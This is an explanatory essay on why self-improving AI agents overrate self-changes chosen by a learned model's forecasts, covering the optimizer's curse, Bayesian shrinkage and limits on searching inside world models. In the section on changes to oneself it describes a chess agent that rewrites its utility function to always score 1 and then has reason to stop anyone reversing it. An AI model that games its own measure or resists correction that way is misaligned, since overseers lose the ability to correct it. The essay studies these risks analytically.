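# Why an agent overestimates the changes to itself that it picks inside its own learned model

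## An agent that chooses its own changes by predicted benefit

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes parts of itself to do its tasks better. It may change its weights (the numbers inside the neural network), the program code around the network, its written instructions, its tools or its training procedure. Such an agent can usually think of many changes and has to decide which to keep. It can try each one on real tasks, which is slow, or it can predict the effect of each and adopt the one with the best prediction. Changes picked by prediction tend to help less than predicted. This happens even when the predictor isn't biased towards optimism, and much of the explanation is ordinary statistics.

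### The loop

Some agents already change themselves. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language-model agent rewrite its own weights between periods of work in a simulated household. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that keep the language model fixed and rewrite the prompts, code and tools around it, along with the logic that connects them.

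Most self-improving agents test changes before adopting them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, call this evaluate-and-select: the system runs candidate versions on a set of tasks and uses the scores to decide which to develop further. Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, so 16 candidates and 600 tasks require 9,600 runs. Their own system skips these runs. It reads the code of several alternative changes, combines the ones that fit together and checks only that the result works as a program. This can evidently work. On one coding benchmark, the system's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, while a test-driven rival reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long.

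When a numerical forecast does the choosing, the loop in its simplest form runs as follows:

1. The agent proposes several changes to its present version.
2. A learned model forecasts how much each change would improve performance.
3. The agent adopts the change with the highest forecast, provided the forecast is above zero.
4. The changed agent becomes the present version and proposes the next batch.

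A learned model, or world model, is fitted to past data and predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action or makes a given change. *Memento 3* (2026) uses the term "model-based recursive self-improvement" for a process in which an agent keeps revising its world model and uses it to predict the consequences of candidate actions.

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, built something close to the four-step loop. Their system drafts an edit to the agent's code. A predictor then uses the draft, the present version's results and an archive of earlier edits to forecast how the edited agent would do on each task. The system averages these forecasts into a predicted score and subtracts the predictor's average overestimate so far. If the corrected score falls below the present version's actual score, the agent gets one chance to revise the draft. The system then runs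 the edited agent on real tasks whatever the forecast. An agent that adopts edits on the forecast alone is therefore an idealisation of this design, useful for showing what happens when predictions go unchecked.

### Policies, returns and gains

Some of the terms here come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the total reward it collects, and the horizon is how many steps ahead rewards count. Theorists often set the horizon through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards more than earlier ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which gives 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent that changes itself swaps one policy for another, and the change helps only if the new policy earns a higher return in the real setting.

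The predicted gain of a change is the improvement over the current version that the learned model forecasts. The measured gain is the improvement found by running the changed agent on a finite set of test items. The true gain is the average improvement the change would deliver in the real setting, which nobody observes directly. Overstatement is the predicted or measured gain of the chosen change minus its true gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way for measured gains, but replaces the real setting with a large set of items that the loop never uses for selection.

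On one night, the household agent's own tests showed more completed tasks after an edit, but a separate set of reserved tasks did not confirm the increase, so the agent withdrew the edit. Over four nights it kept one edit, which raised its completion rate on new tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. This real gain of 3.6 percentage points is about as large as the false gain that selection alone can produce.

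### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. Its simplest example, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard error (the typical size of a miss) of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

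A simpler example shows where the 0.85 comes from. If two options have equal value, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount, then at least one estimate is too high three times in four. In those cases, the chooser picks an overestimated option.

The overestimate grows with the number of options. The table combines Smith and Winkler's figures with Hu and Tang's value for 16 options. Its last column applies them to an agent considering changes that do nothing, when its learned model forecasts each gain with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

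| Useless changes considered | Average forecast of the best, in standard errors | The same, at 2 points per standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 points |

The best of 16 useless changes therefore has a predicted benefit of about 3.5 points. If the agent adopts it and then repeats the process with 16 new changes, and the prediction errors are new each time, the predicted gains add up to about 35 points over ten rounds, even though the agent has not improved.

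It is tempting to think that unbiased forecasts would prevent this. But a forecast is unbiased when its error averages zero for an option fixed in advance, and the agent does not fix the option in advance. It lets the forecasts pick. Ben-Haim's proof takes a few lines. Write g for a true gain and ĝ for its forecast, let c be the change the agent chooses and b the change that is truly best. The chosen change has the highest forecast, so ĝ(c) ≥ ĝ(b). The best change has the highest true gain, so g(c) ≤ g(b). Subtracting gives

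ĝ(c) − g(c) ≥ ĝ(b) − g(b).

The truly best change, b, does not depend on the forecasts, so the right-hand side averages zero if the forecasts are unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the overstatement, therefore averages at least zero, and it averages more than zero whenever errors sometimes lead the agent to choose something other than b.

The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler found that the average disappointment fell from 0.85 standard errors for three equally good options to 0.22 when the options were spaced one standard error apart. In the second case, the best option was chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the disappointment was close to zero. The curse therefore mainly inflates the forecast, and the choice itself may still be right. The overestimate is largest when the candidates hardly differ,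 as is likely with many small rewrites of the same instruction.

Errors that all candidates share do less harm. Hu and Tang point out that a loop compares every candidate with the same current version on the same items, so a lucky or unlucky score for the current version shifts all the measured gains by the same amount and doesn't affect which candidate wins. The selection effect comes from the errors specific to each candidate.

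An agent can overestimate a change even when it evaluates only one candidate, if it keeps that candidate only when it predicts a gain. Hu and Tang consider a harmful change whose true effect is a loss of one standard error. The average error across all such changes is zero, but among those the agent keeps, it is about 1.53 standard errors. If one standard error is 2 points, a kept change that really loses 2 points looks, on average, like a gain of about 1 point.

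### Chance errors and errors that a search finds

All of these examples assume that the forecast errors are random and unrelated to one another. The size of the resulting overstatement can be calculated. It grows with the number of candidates, but more and more slowly (it roughly doubles when the number rises from 3 to 16), and it shrinks with better data.

A learned model can also be systematically wrong. Suppose that every past change that made the household agent reason longer had raised its score. A model fitted to those records would predict more gains from longer reasoning. But replies in that household are limited to 512 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), and on about a third of its practice steps the agent hit the limit before naming an action. Beyond some length, more reasoning means more steps that end without an action. A model with no records of reasoning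 beyond that length cannot reflect this, so a search for the highest forecast would favor changes that make the agent reason too long.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates and using them to earn high returns in the model that do not carry over to the true environment. The problem starts where data are scarce, and planning inside the model provides no real trial and error to correct it.

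*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, makes the same distinction under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. "Regressional" Goodhart is the optimizer's curse. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to options outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. According to the essay, this second kind may go unnoticed under weak optimisation and appear abruptly under strong optimisation. For a self-improving agent, a good record with a dozen modest proposals would then be weak evidence of how a search through ten thousand will turn out.

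The line between chance errors and errors that a search can exploit is not sharp. Once training ends, every error in a learned model is fixed, and running the same deterministic forecast twice gives the same mistake. Here, an error counts as chance if it has no pattern that a search could follow towards larger errors. For chance errors, the agent can use the number of candidates and the standard error to estimate how much to discount the predicted benefit. No similar calculation works in a region where the model has no data.

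### What is different about changes to oneself

An agent that chooses changes to itself may be a different decision maker afterwards, unlike someone who uses decision analysis to choose how to develop an oil field. No single study establishes the differences below, which are inferences that combine the statistics of selection with work on self-modifying agents.

An agent's task records cover only its current and past versions. A changed agent will act differently, reach other situations and make other mistakes, so the agent has to forecast the behavior of a system for which it has no records. *Embedded Agency* adds that, even in principle, an agent cannot contain a complete model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the whole agent. An archive of past changes and their results, like the one Xie and colleagues use, helps mainly with changes that resemble those already in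 it.

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) compares several kinds of imperfect agent that can rewrite themselves at will. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate model of its environment faces the same worst-case loss as one that cannot self-modify, and that loss does not grow with time. If an agent instead makes errors of at most ε in choosing, its worst-case loss after t steps is ε/γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could have attained. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound reaches that ceiling by step 67. The reassuring result for inaccurate models assumes that the error is about the environment and stays within a fixed bound. But a learned model of self-changes makes errors about the agent itself, and nothing guarantees a bound on those errors for versions of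 the agent that do not yet exist.

An accepted change can also alter whatever proposes or judges the next one. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, sort self-changes into five kinds, including changes to the scheduler that selects and approves edits. An agent that overestimates a change to an ordinary tool loses some performance on tasks that use the tool, but if it overestimates a change to its proposer or judge, the mistake affects every later round. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a successful first update leaves the agent with no chance of generating another qualifying improvement.

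Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the measure by which it rates outcomes, with one that always returns 1, making it perfect by the new measure. They conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent with a faulty learned model can judge the future by its current utility function and still fail to anticipate those consequences. Xie and colleagues let their agent edit its own predictor, but a new predictor replaces the old one only if it forecasts better on results that came in after the edit, and the agent cannot change the error measure.

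Finally, some changes are hard to undo. Because software is easy to copy, both the household agent and Xie and colleagues' system keep earlier versions to fall back on. When a change is easy to reverse, overestimating it wastes little more than one round. But reversing it requires that the old version survives and that something outside the changed part can restore it. The chess agent, once it has its new utility function, has a reason to stop anyone from changing it back. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't bring back files that a worse version deleted, and the records the worse version left behind may go into the next learned model.

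There are four main proposals for dealing with this problem. An agent can discount each forecast according to its reliability, limit its search inside the learned model, subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, or treat forecasts as suggestions and accept a change only after a real test or a proof. Advocates of these proposals disagree about whether chance or systematic error causes most of the overestimation, whether an agent can tell where its own model is unreliable, and how far real tests remain practical and trustworthy when an agent uses them repeatedly.

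## First view: discount each prediction by its reliability

The simplest remedy is to adjust the forecasts without changing the search or the learned model. The adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, moves each forecast towards the average for similar cases, and moves it further when the forecast is less reliable. With the right amount of shrinkage, an agent could pick the change with the best forecast out of ten thousand and still get, on average, the result it expected.

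The idea comes from research on business decisions. In 1984, J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprise", the gap between a decision's outcome and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler used the term when they named the optimizer's curse, and they proposed Bayesian statistics as the cure, calling it "disciplined skepticism". A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values before it sees any estimates, and combines it with the estimates to get a posterior distribution. It then ranks its options by their posterior means (the averages of these updated distributions) instead of by the raw forecasts.

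### How large the discount should be

Suppose the true gains of an agent's proposed changes follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s². The learned model's forecast ĝ of a true gain g misses by an error that also follows a bell curve, with mean zero and variance e². Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves, so the posterior probability of a true gain g is proportional to

exp[ −(g − m)²/(2s²) − (ĝ − g)²/(2e²) ].

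This is another bell curve, and its mean lies at its peak. At the peak the two pulls balance, (g − m)/s² = (ĝ − g)/e², and solving for g gives

posterior mean = m + w(ĝ − m), with w = s²/(s² + e²).

The weight w is the share of the variation among forecasts that reflects real differences between the changes. If the forecasts are nearly exact, w is close to 1 and the agent barely adjusts them. If they are mostly noise, w is close to 0 and the agent expects every change to be about average.

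### Why the disappointment goes away

The proof that this works is even shorter than the proof of the curse. Let μ(i) be the posterior mean of change i given all the forecasts in the batch, and let c be the change the agent chooses. The agent looks only at the forecasts, so the forecasts determine c. Given those forecasts, the average true gain of c is μ(c), because that is what a posterior mean is. This holds for every possible batch, so it also holds on average over all batches:

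E[g(c)] = E[μ(c)].

This argument holds for any number of candidates, whether or not the distributions are normal or the errors are independent. The agent also doesn't have to choose the candidate with the highest posterior mean, although doing so maximizes the expected true gain.

An unbiased forecast is right on average for a change with a given true gain, while a posterior mean is right on average for a given set of forecasts. When the agent chooses, it knows the forecasts but not the true gains. This is why choosing by unbiased forecasts leads to disappointment and choosing by posterior means doesn't. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of proper conditioning.

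The same set-up shows how much an agent overestimates if it skips the discount. The forecasts have variance s² + e², so the highest of K independent forecasts averages m + √(s² + e²) × M, where M is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. Only the fraction w of the excess over m is real. The expected overstatement is the rest:

e²/√(s² + e²) × M.

The table shows what happens to the best-looking of 16 candidate changes as the forecasts get worse, with m = 0 and s = 1 percentage point. For K = 16, M is 1.766.

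| Typical forecast error e | Weight w | Best forecast | Its expected true gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.80 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| 1 point | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 points | 0.20 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 4 points | 0.06 | 7.28 | 0.43 | 6.85 |

A less accurate learned model produces a higher best forecast and a smaller real improvement. With e = 2, the agent predicts a gain of 3.95 points from its chosen change but should expect 0.79. Shrinkage corrects the expectation but doesn't recover the lost gain. An agent that could see the true gains would pick a change worth 1.77 points on average.

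The spread of the true gains matters as much as the forecast error, and here Smith and Winkler's original numbers for three evenly spaced options were wrong. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out an error in their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures:

| Spacing, in standard errors | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
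|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The figure of 0.22 quoted earlier should therefore be 0.54. The wrong column still circulates, and Ben-Haim reproduced it in lecture notes dated 2019. The chances of choosing correctly were right, but the curse shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested, so even an agent that picks the best change nine times in ten needs to discount its predictions somewhat.

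### When the discount changes the decision

If every prediction is equally reliable and every change comes from the same prior, discounting doesn't alter the ranking, so the agent picks the same change but expects less from it. In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman sees the problem as the inflated estimate rather than the decision.

That is only partly reassuring for a self-improving agent, which must also decide whether to adopt any edit at all. Suppose most edits to a working system do some harm, so m = −1, with s = 1 and e = 2 as before. The best of 16 forecasts then averages 2.95 points, and an agent that adopts any edit with a positive forecast will nearly always adopt that one. The edit's expected true gain is −1 + 0.79 = −0.21 points. After the discount, the expected gain is positive only if the original forecast is above 4 points, which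 happens for the best of 16 in about 18% of rounds. In the other rounds the agent should keep its present version.

Discounting can change the ranking of edits when some forecasts are more reliable than others. With m = 0 and s = 1, a familiar kind of edit with e = 1 and a forecast of 2 points is worth 1 point after the discount. A less familiar edit with e = 3 and a forecast of 5 points is worth half a point. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrated this reversal with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

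Overestimates can also accumulate when a plan has several stages. In a 2007 paper, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied decision trees in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then picks between two options whose payoffs are uncertain. Anyone who values the whole tree by the best-looking option in each situation overvalues it. No one seems to have applied this result to self-improvement, but it extends naturally. An agent may value a change partly for the further changes it would make possible. If it rates each later stage by its best forecast, it will favour whichever path offers the most uncertain options, and so make a worse first choice.

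### Estimating the weight

The result E[g(c)] = E[μ(c)] averages over the agent's own prior and the distribution of forecast errors it assumes. The agent avoids disappointment in the real world only if these match the actual distributions of gains and errors. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes this point and adds that people's priors are usually too wide, because people use them to express ignorance, so some of the bias remains.

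In the running example, take an agent that wrongly believes s = 2 when really s = 1. It uses w = 0.5 where 0.2 is right, so it expects 1.97 points from its chosen change and gets 0.79. If w′ is the weight the agent uses, the disappointment that remains is

(w′ − w) × √(s² + e²) × M.

M grows with the number of candidates, so a longer search magnifies the effect of any mistake in the weight. With 1,000 candidates, the same agent expects to gain 3.62 points but gains 1.45. A mistake about m makes the estimate wrong even without a search. If the average change loses a point but the agent assumes it has no effect, the agent expects to gain 0.59 points from the best of 16 candidates but loses 0.21.

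The agent can't learn the right weight from its forecasts alone. Their spread depends only on s² + e², and a total of 5 fits both s = 1 with e = 2 and s = 2 with e = 1. The forecasts look the same in both cases, but the best forecast of 3.95 is worth 0.79 points in the first and 3.16 in the second. The agent needs other evidence of how accurate its forecasts are.

The agent can estimate the weight w by testing some of its changes and plotting measured gains against predicted gains. The slope of the best-fitting line is an estimate of w. Noise in the tests makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the agent chooses which changes to test based only on the forecasts. If the measured gains have a standard error of 2 points, about 100 tested changes are enough to estimate w to within roughly 0.1. That is a lot of testing when the purpose of forecasting was to avoid tests,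 but the agent can use the result on many later forecasts of the same kind.

Xie and colleagues' system uses such records to calculate a flat correction, which removes a constant bias but subtracts the same amount from large and small predicted gains. In the example with w = 0.2 and m = 0, the right deduction is 1.6 points from a forecast of 2 and 8 points from a forecast of 10.

### Shrinkage on real experiments

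Technology companies face a similar selection problem. They test thousands of product changes on random groups of users, launch the ones that look good and then want to know how much the launches achieved. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examines 167 experiments at Meta that the company later repeated on new users. The original, undiscounted results differed from the repeat results by 0.128 percentage points on average. A uniform discount reduced the average difference to 0.112 points, and the paper's own method, which discounts extreme results less, reduced it to 0.101. Part of the remaining difference comes from noise in the repeats.

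A prior fitted to past experiments helps with actual data, but it leaves most of the error. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, the benefit depended on how well the prior matched the distribution of true effects. When the two matched, the uniform discount removed the selection bias at every threshold they tried. When true effects were occasionally much larger than a bell curve would predict, the discount shrank the estimates for real successes too much, and in the most extreme case it did worse than no discount.

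Their remedy gives each experiment its own prior variance, (ĝ² + s²)/4 when the prior mean is zero, so the discount nearly disappears for very large results. That suits randomised experiments, where an enormous result probably reflects a large effect. It would work much less well for a search through a learned model, because if the search has found a place where the model is badly wrong, the largest forecasts most need a discount. With s = 1 and e = 2, the formula reduces a forecast of 3.95 to about 2.0, when the right answer is 0.79, and reduces a forecast of 20 only to about 19.2. The Meta experiments can't show which pattern holds for self-changes, since random assignment protects them from the systematic errors that such a search exploits.

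### Shared errors and repeated forecasts

The formula for w treats each forecast separately, which is a mistake when their errors are related. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. An error in that estimate doesn't affect which plan looks best, so an agent that applied the full discount would be too pessimistic.

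A Bayesian agent can account for shared error by looking at the whole batch of forecasts. Suppose the error variance is 4, of which 3 is shared by all 16 candidates and 1 is specific to each, with s = 1 and m = 0. In one round the forecasts average 0 and the best is 2.5. In another they average 3 and the best is 5.5. If the agent discounts the best forecast on its own, it expects 0.5 points in the first round and 1.1 in the second. If it first uses the batch average to estimate the shared error, it expects 1.25 and 1.31, because it attributes almost all of the three extra points in the second round to that error. But this estimate depends on a firm value for m, because an agent that doesn't know how good its proposals usually are can't tell whether high forecasts come from a promising batch or an overoptimistic model.

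According to Mudd and colleagues, a Bayesian needs no further correction after choosing among different changes, but does need one after testing a single change many times and keeping only the successes. A learned model that gives a slightly different answer on each run makes this mistake easy. If an agent with s = 1 and e = 2 runs 16 independent forecasts of one change, keeps the highest and discounts it as if it were the only one, it expects 0.71 points, although such changes average zero. It should average the 16 forecasts instead. A search that keeps generating near-copies of the same edit could make the same mistake without any single step looking wrong.

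The discount can also be too strong when something besides the forecast influenced the choice. In another of Mudd and colleagues' simulations, an experiment had to do well on two related measures to count as a success, but the analysis used only one. The uniform discount was then too large because it didn't account for favourable evidence from the other measure.

### The dispute over priors

Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects that the prior is usually missing. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) he accepts that the Bayesian method may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of records of both predicted and actual results. But for most of the choices he has in mind, no such records exist, so people guess, and a calculation built on a guess looks rigorous when it isn't. He writes that "a state of ignorance is not a probability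 distribution." His own guess at the chance of whole-brain emulation in his lifetime starts at 1 in 10,000, moves to 1 in 100, and settles at 1 in 1,000.

In one of Christian Smith's examples, research shows that a vitamin supplement works at a certain dose, and a charity plans to give three times as much. An analyst who doesn't know how the benefit changes with the dose might assume a 50% chance that it rises faster than the dose and a 50% chance that it rises more slowly. Smith thinks it would be better to learn about vitamins. An agent whose records cover small edits to its instructions is in a similar position to the analyst when it considers a new training procedure.

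The usual Bayesian reply is that there is no alternative to using a prior. In the discussion of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that an agent always has a prior, even if it is only a blend of several that seem reasonable, and that being unsure of one's inputs is a different problem from the curse. He asked why extra caution, if it is good advice for choosing the top option, isn't equally good advice for an option picked at random. He also warned that too much scepticism biases the choice towards options that are reliable but mediocre.

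Another participant answered that Smith and Winkler's theorem holds for any prior, and so can't guarantee anything about later measurements. In a small version of his coin example, an agent wants to pick the coin most likely to land heads. It knows that one coin lands heads 70% of the time. Eight others are fair, but the agent doesn't know this and considers every possible bias equally likely. It flips each of the eight twice. Any coin that lands heads both times gets a posterior mean of 75% and beats the known coin. The chance that this happens with at least one of the eight is about 90%, so the agent picks the best coin about 10% of the time, slightly less often than if it had picked one of the nine at random.

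His opponent replied that the agent had the wrong prior, and that the example relies on facts the agent lacks. The formula for a mistaken weight shows how both can be right. If w′ = w, the number of candidates doesn't affect the disappointment, as the Bayesian says, but if w′ is too large, every added candidate makes it worse, as the critic says. In practice, they disagree about how close an agent can expect to get to the right weight.

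The Bayesian has the better case for routine changes. An agent that makes hundreds of similar edits and tests a good share of them has the records that Christian Smith asks for, and it can check its weight against new results. The case is much weaker for changes unlike any in the data, because the errors there may not average zero, and shrinkage reduces a systematic error without removing it. If a forecast is 20 points too high, a weight of 0.2 still leaves 4 points of overstatement. A careful Bayesian would assign a much larger e to an unfamiliar change, which brings the estimate back towards m. But the agent first has to recognise that the change is unfamiliar, and m is the average gain of the changes it already knows.

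## Second view: limit the search inside the model

Shrinkage works poorly on changes unlike any the agent has tried, so the agent can instead try to keep its search away from them. It can look fewer steps ahead in its learned model, select less aggressively among the candidates, or stay close to its present version. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from reinforcement learning, where the learned model predicts an environment and the agent searches for a better policy for acting in it.

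### How a search finds a model's mistakes

World models in reinforcement learning usually predict one step at a time. To forecast a whole run, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, so a mistake at one step makes the later predictions wrong too. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of predicting a wrong state at each step, and a simulated run never recovers from a mistake. Then 14% of runs have gone wrong after 15 steps, 87% after 200 and more than 99% after 500.

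The search adds to the problem because it tends to pick options on which the model has little data. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 changes, none of which has any effect. It has plenty of records of changes like 900 of them, and its forecasts for those are typically off by 1 point. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and their forecasts are typically off by 3 points. The change with the highest forecast almost always comes from the unfamiliar 100, and its forecast averages about 7.5 points even though its true gain is zero. Policy training drifts towards states with little data in the same way, but more gradually.

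Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the model's error on the new policy from its error on the present one. Write η for the true return of the present policy, η′ for that of the new policy, and η̃ and η̃′ for the model's estimates. Then

η′ − η ≥ (η̃′ − η̃) − |η′ − η̃′| − |η − η̃|.

If the model predicts a gain of 8 points, and its estimates are off by at most 5 points for the new policy and 2 for the present one, the true gain is at least 8 − 5 − 2 = 1 point. The agent can reduce the error on its present policy by running that policy. Fröhlich and colleagues' method replays recorded steps of the present policy and uses the model only to predict how the outcome would differ if the action differed. When the action stays the same, the model's two predictions cancel and the forecast equals the recorded outcome. A self-improving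 agent could similarly add the predicted difference to its present version's measured score. The error on the new version would remain, and searching inside the model increases that error.

### A simulated game and short simulated runs

In an early and much-cited case, *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a level from the video game *Doom*, where the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code. Another predicted the next code and whether the player would die, and a small controller learned to choose moves inside this imagined game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and points out that an agent trained this way optimises "against the quirks of a neural network."

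Ha and Schmidhuber dealt with this by adding randomness. Their model gives a probability distribution over possible next codes, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. At a higher temperature, a trick that relies on one particular wrong prediction no longer works reliably. The conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that raising the temperature helped keep the controller from exploiting the model's flaws. Agents that did well at higher temperatures also generally did better in the normal setting. The instructions for reproducing the experiment, *world models experiments* (2018), set the temperature to 1.25. Randomness makes exploitation harder but doesn't show whether it has stopped, so Ha and Schmidhuber still had to test their agent in the original game.

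Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, shortened the simulated runs instead. Their method collects real data with the current policy, fits the model to all the data so far, and then starts many short simulated runs from states the agent visited in the real environment. It trains the policy on these runs and repeats the cycle. Each simulated run therefore starts where the model has data and ends before it can move far from that data.

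Janner and colleagues' theory at first implied that an agent shouldn't use a model at all. They proved that a policy's true return is at least its predicted return minus a margin that grows with the square of the effective horizon. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a one-step model error of 0.01, the margin is 198 points even for the policy that gathered the data, though no policy can earn more than 100. A similar bound for simulated runs of k steps is best at k = 0. They then measured how fast the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that gathered the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, and when the measured error is low enough, the bound is best at some k above 0.

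The experiments used simulated robots and tasks of 1,000 steps. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading method without a model achieved in 3 million. On Hopper, which has one leg, the best schedule lengthened the simulated runs from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step runs kept much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps produced worse policies even though the model was still accurate enough to simulate them, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Janner and colleagues also found that a trained Hopper policy's returns inside the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment, which suggested that the policy might not be exploiting the model at all. The model tended to underestimate real returns.

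Short runs may not be the only reason the method worked. It also used an ensemble, a group of models trained on different samples of the data, and it kept collecting real data with its latest policy. If the policy moved into a region that the model overrated, new data would soon correct the model there. An agent that adopts changes to itself without running them gets no such data.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces the amount of search. Its agent plans three steps ahead in a learned model, takes the first action and then plans again. A standard planner samples 512 action sequences and refines them over six iterations, which takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 model evaluations for each real step. Dream-MPC takes five sequences from an already trained policy and adjusts each of them once, which takes 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. On 24 control tasks, starting from a strong policy, the small search scored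 20.5% higher on average than the large one. In another version, which planned 15 steps ahead without any penalty for uncertainty, predicted returns were quite close to actual returns on the one task they examined. Spieler and Behnke think this is probably because the horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step.

An agent that simulates only a few steps relies on a learned value function to estimate all the reward that comes later, and that function can also be wrong. On a difficult task with a simulated running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that one of the systems underlying their work overestimated these values early in training and underestimated them at the end.

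### Why some reversals are unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, defines exploitation by how the model ranks policies. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its return in the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Under this definition, a model that overrates every policy by 20 points is harmless, because it still puts them in the right order.

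The main theorem covers sets of policies that contain an open subset, meaning that they include some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities in any state. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless the model or the real environment gives every policy the same return, or the model still ranks all the policies correctly.

The proof compares, at each policy, the small adjustment that raises the true return fastest with the one that raises the predicted return fastest. If their directions differ, some other adjustment raises the predicted return and lowers the true one. A small step that way and a small step the opposite way give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. To rule out such pairs, the two directions must agree everywhere in the open subset. But returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement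 throughout that subset extends to all policies, and the model then ranks every policy correctly.

No such theorem holds for a finite list of policies, but a finite list is not guaranteed to be safe either. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues showed that for reward functions, a finite list nearly always allows an imperfect substitute that ranks some policies differently without reversing any pair (for instance, by treating two unequal policies as equal). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows with a counterexample that the same claim fails for world models. The example has two states and two actions, A and B, and gives a reward for choosing A in the first state or B in the second. One policy always makes the rewarded choice, another never does, and a third always chooses A. The first policy does best and the second does worst however the states follow one another, so every world model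 ranks the three policies correctly. No model can be exploited here, but the claim still fails because it requires a model that ranks the policies differently. Whether a given finite list is safe depends on the task, and the paper leaves the general conditions as an open question.

The theorem also doesn't limit how large or how common the reversals are. It applies even to the set of policies whose true return is within 0.1 of the best, but choosing the wrong policy from that set lowers the true return by at most 0.1. A reversal does no damage unless the search ends up on the worse policy. A model with larger one-step errors may also have smaller reversals. In one of the paper's examples, with returns between 0 and 10, the largest reversal was 0.66 for a model with a one-step error of 0.81, and 4.35 for a model with a one-step error of 0.64.

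### How far ahead a model is safe

The same paper shows how to rule out large reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, which is the most probability that it places on wrong next states for any state and action. A reversal counts as larger than ε if the model prefers the worse policy by more than ε and the better policy is really better by more than ε. No such reversal exists if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

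H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

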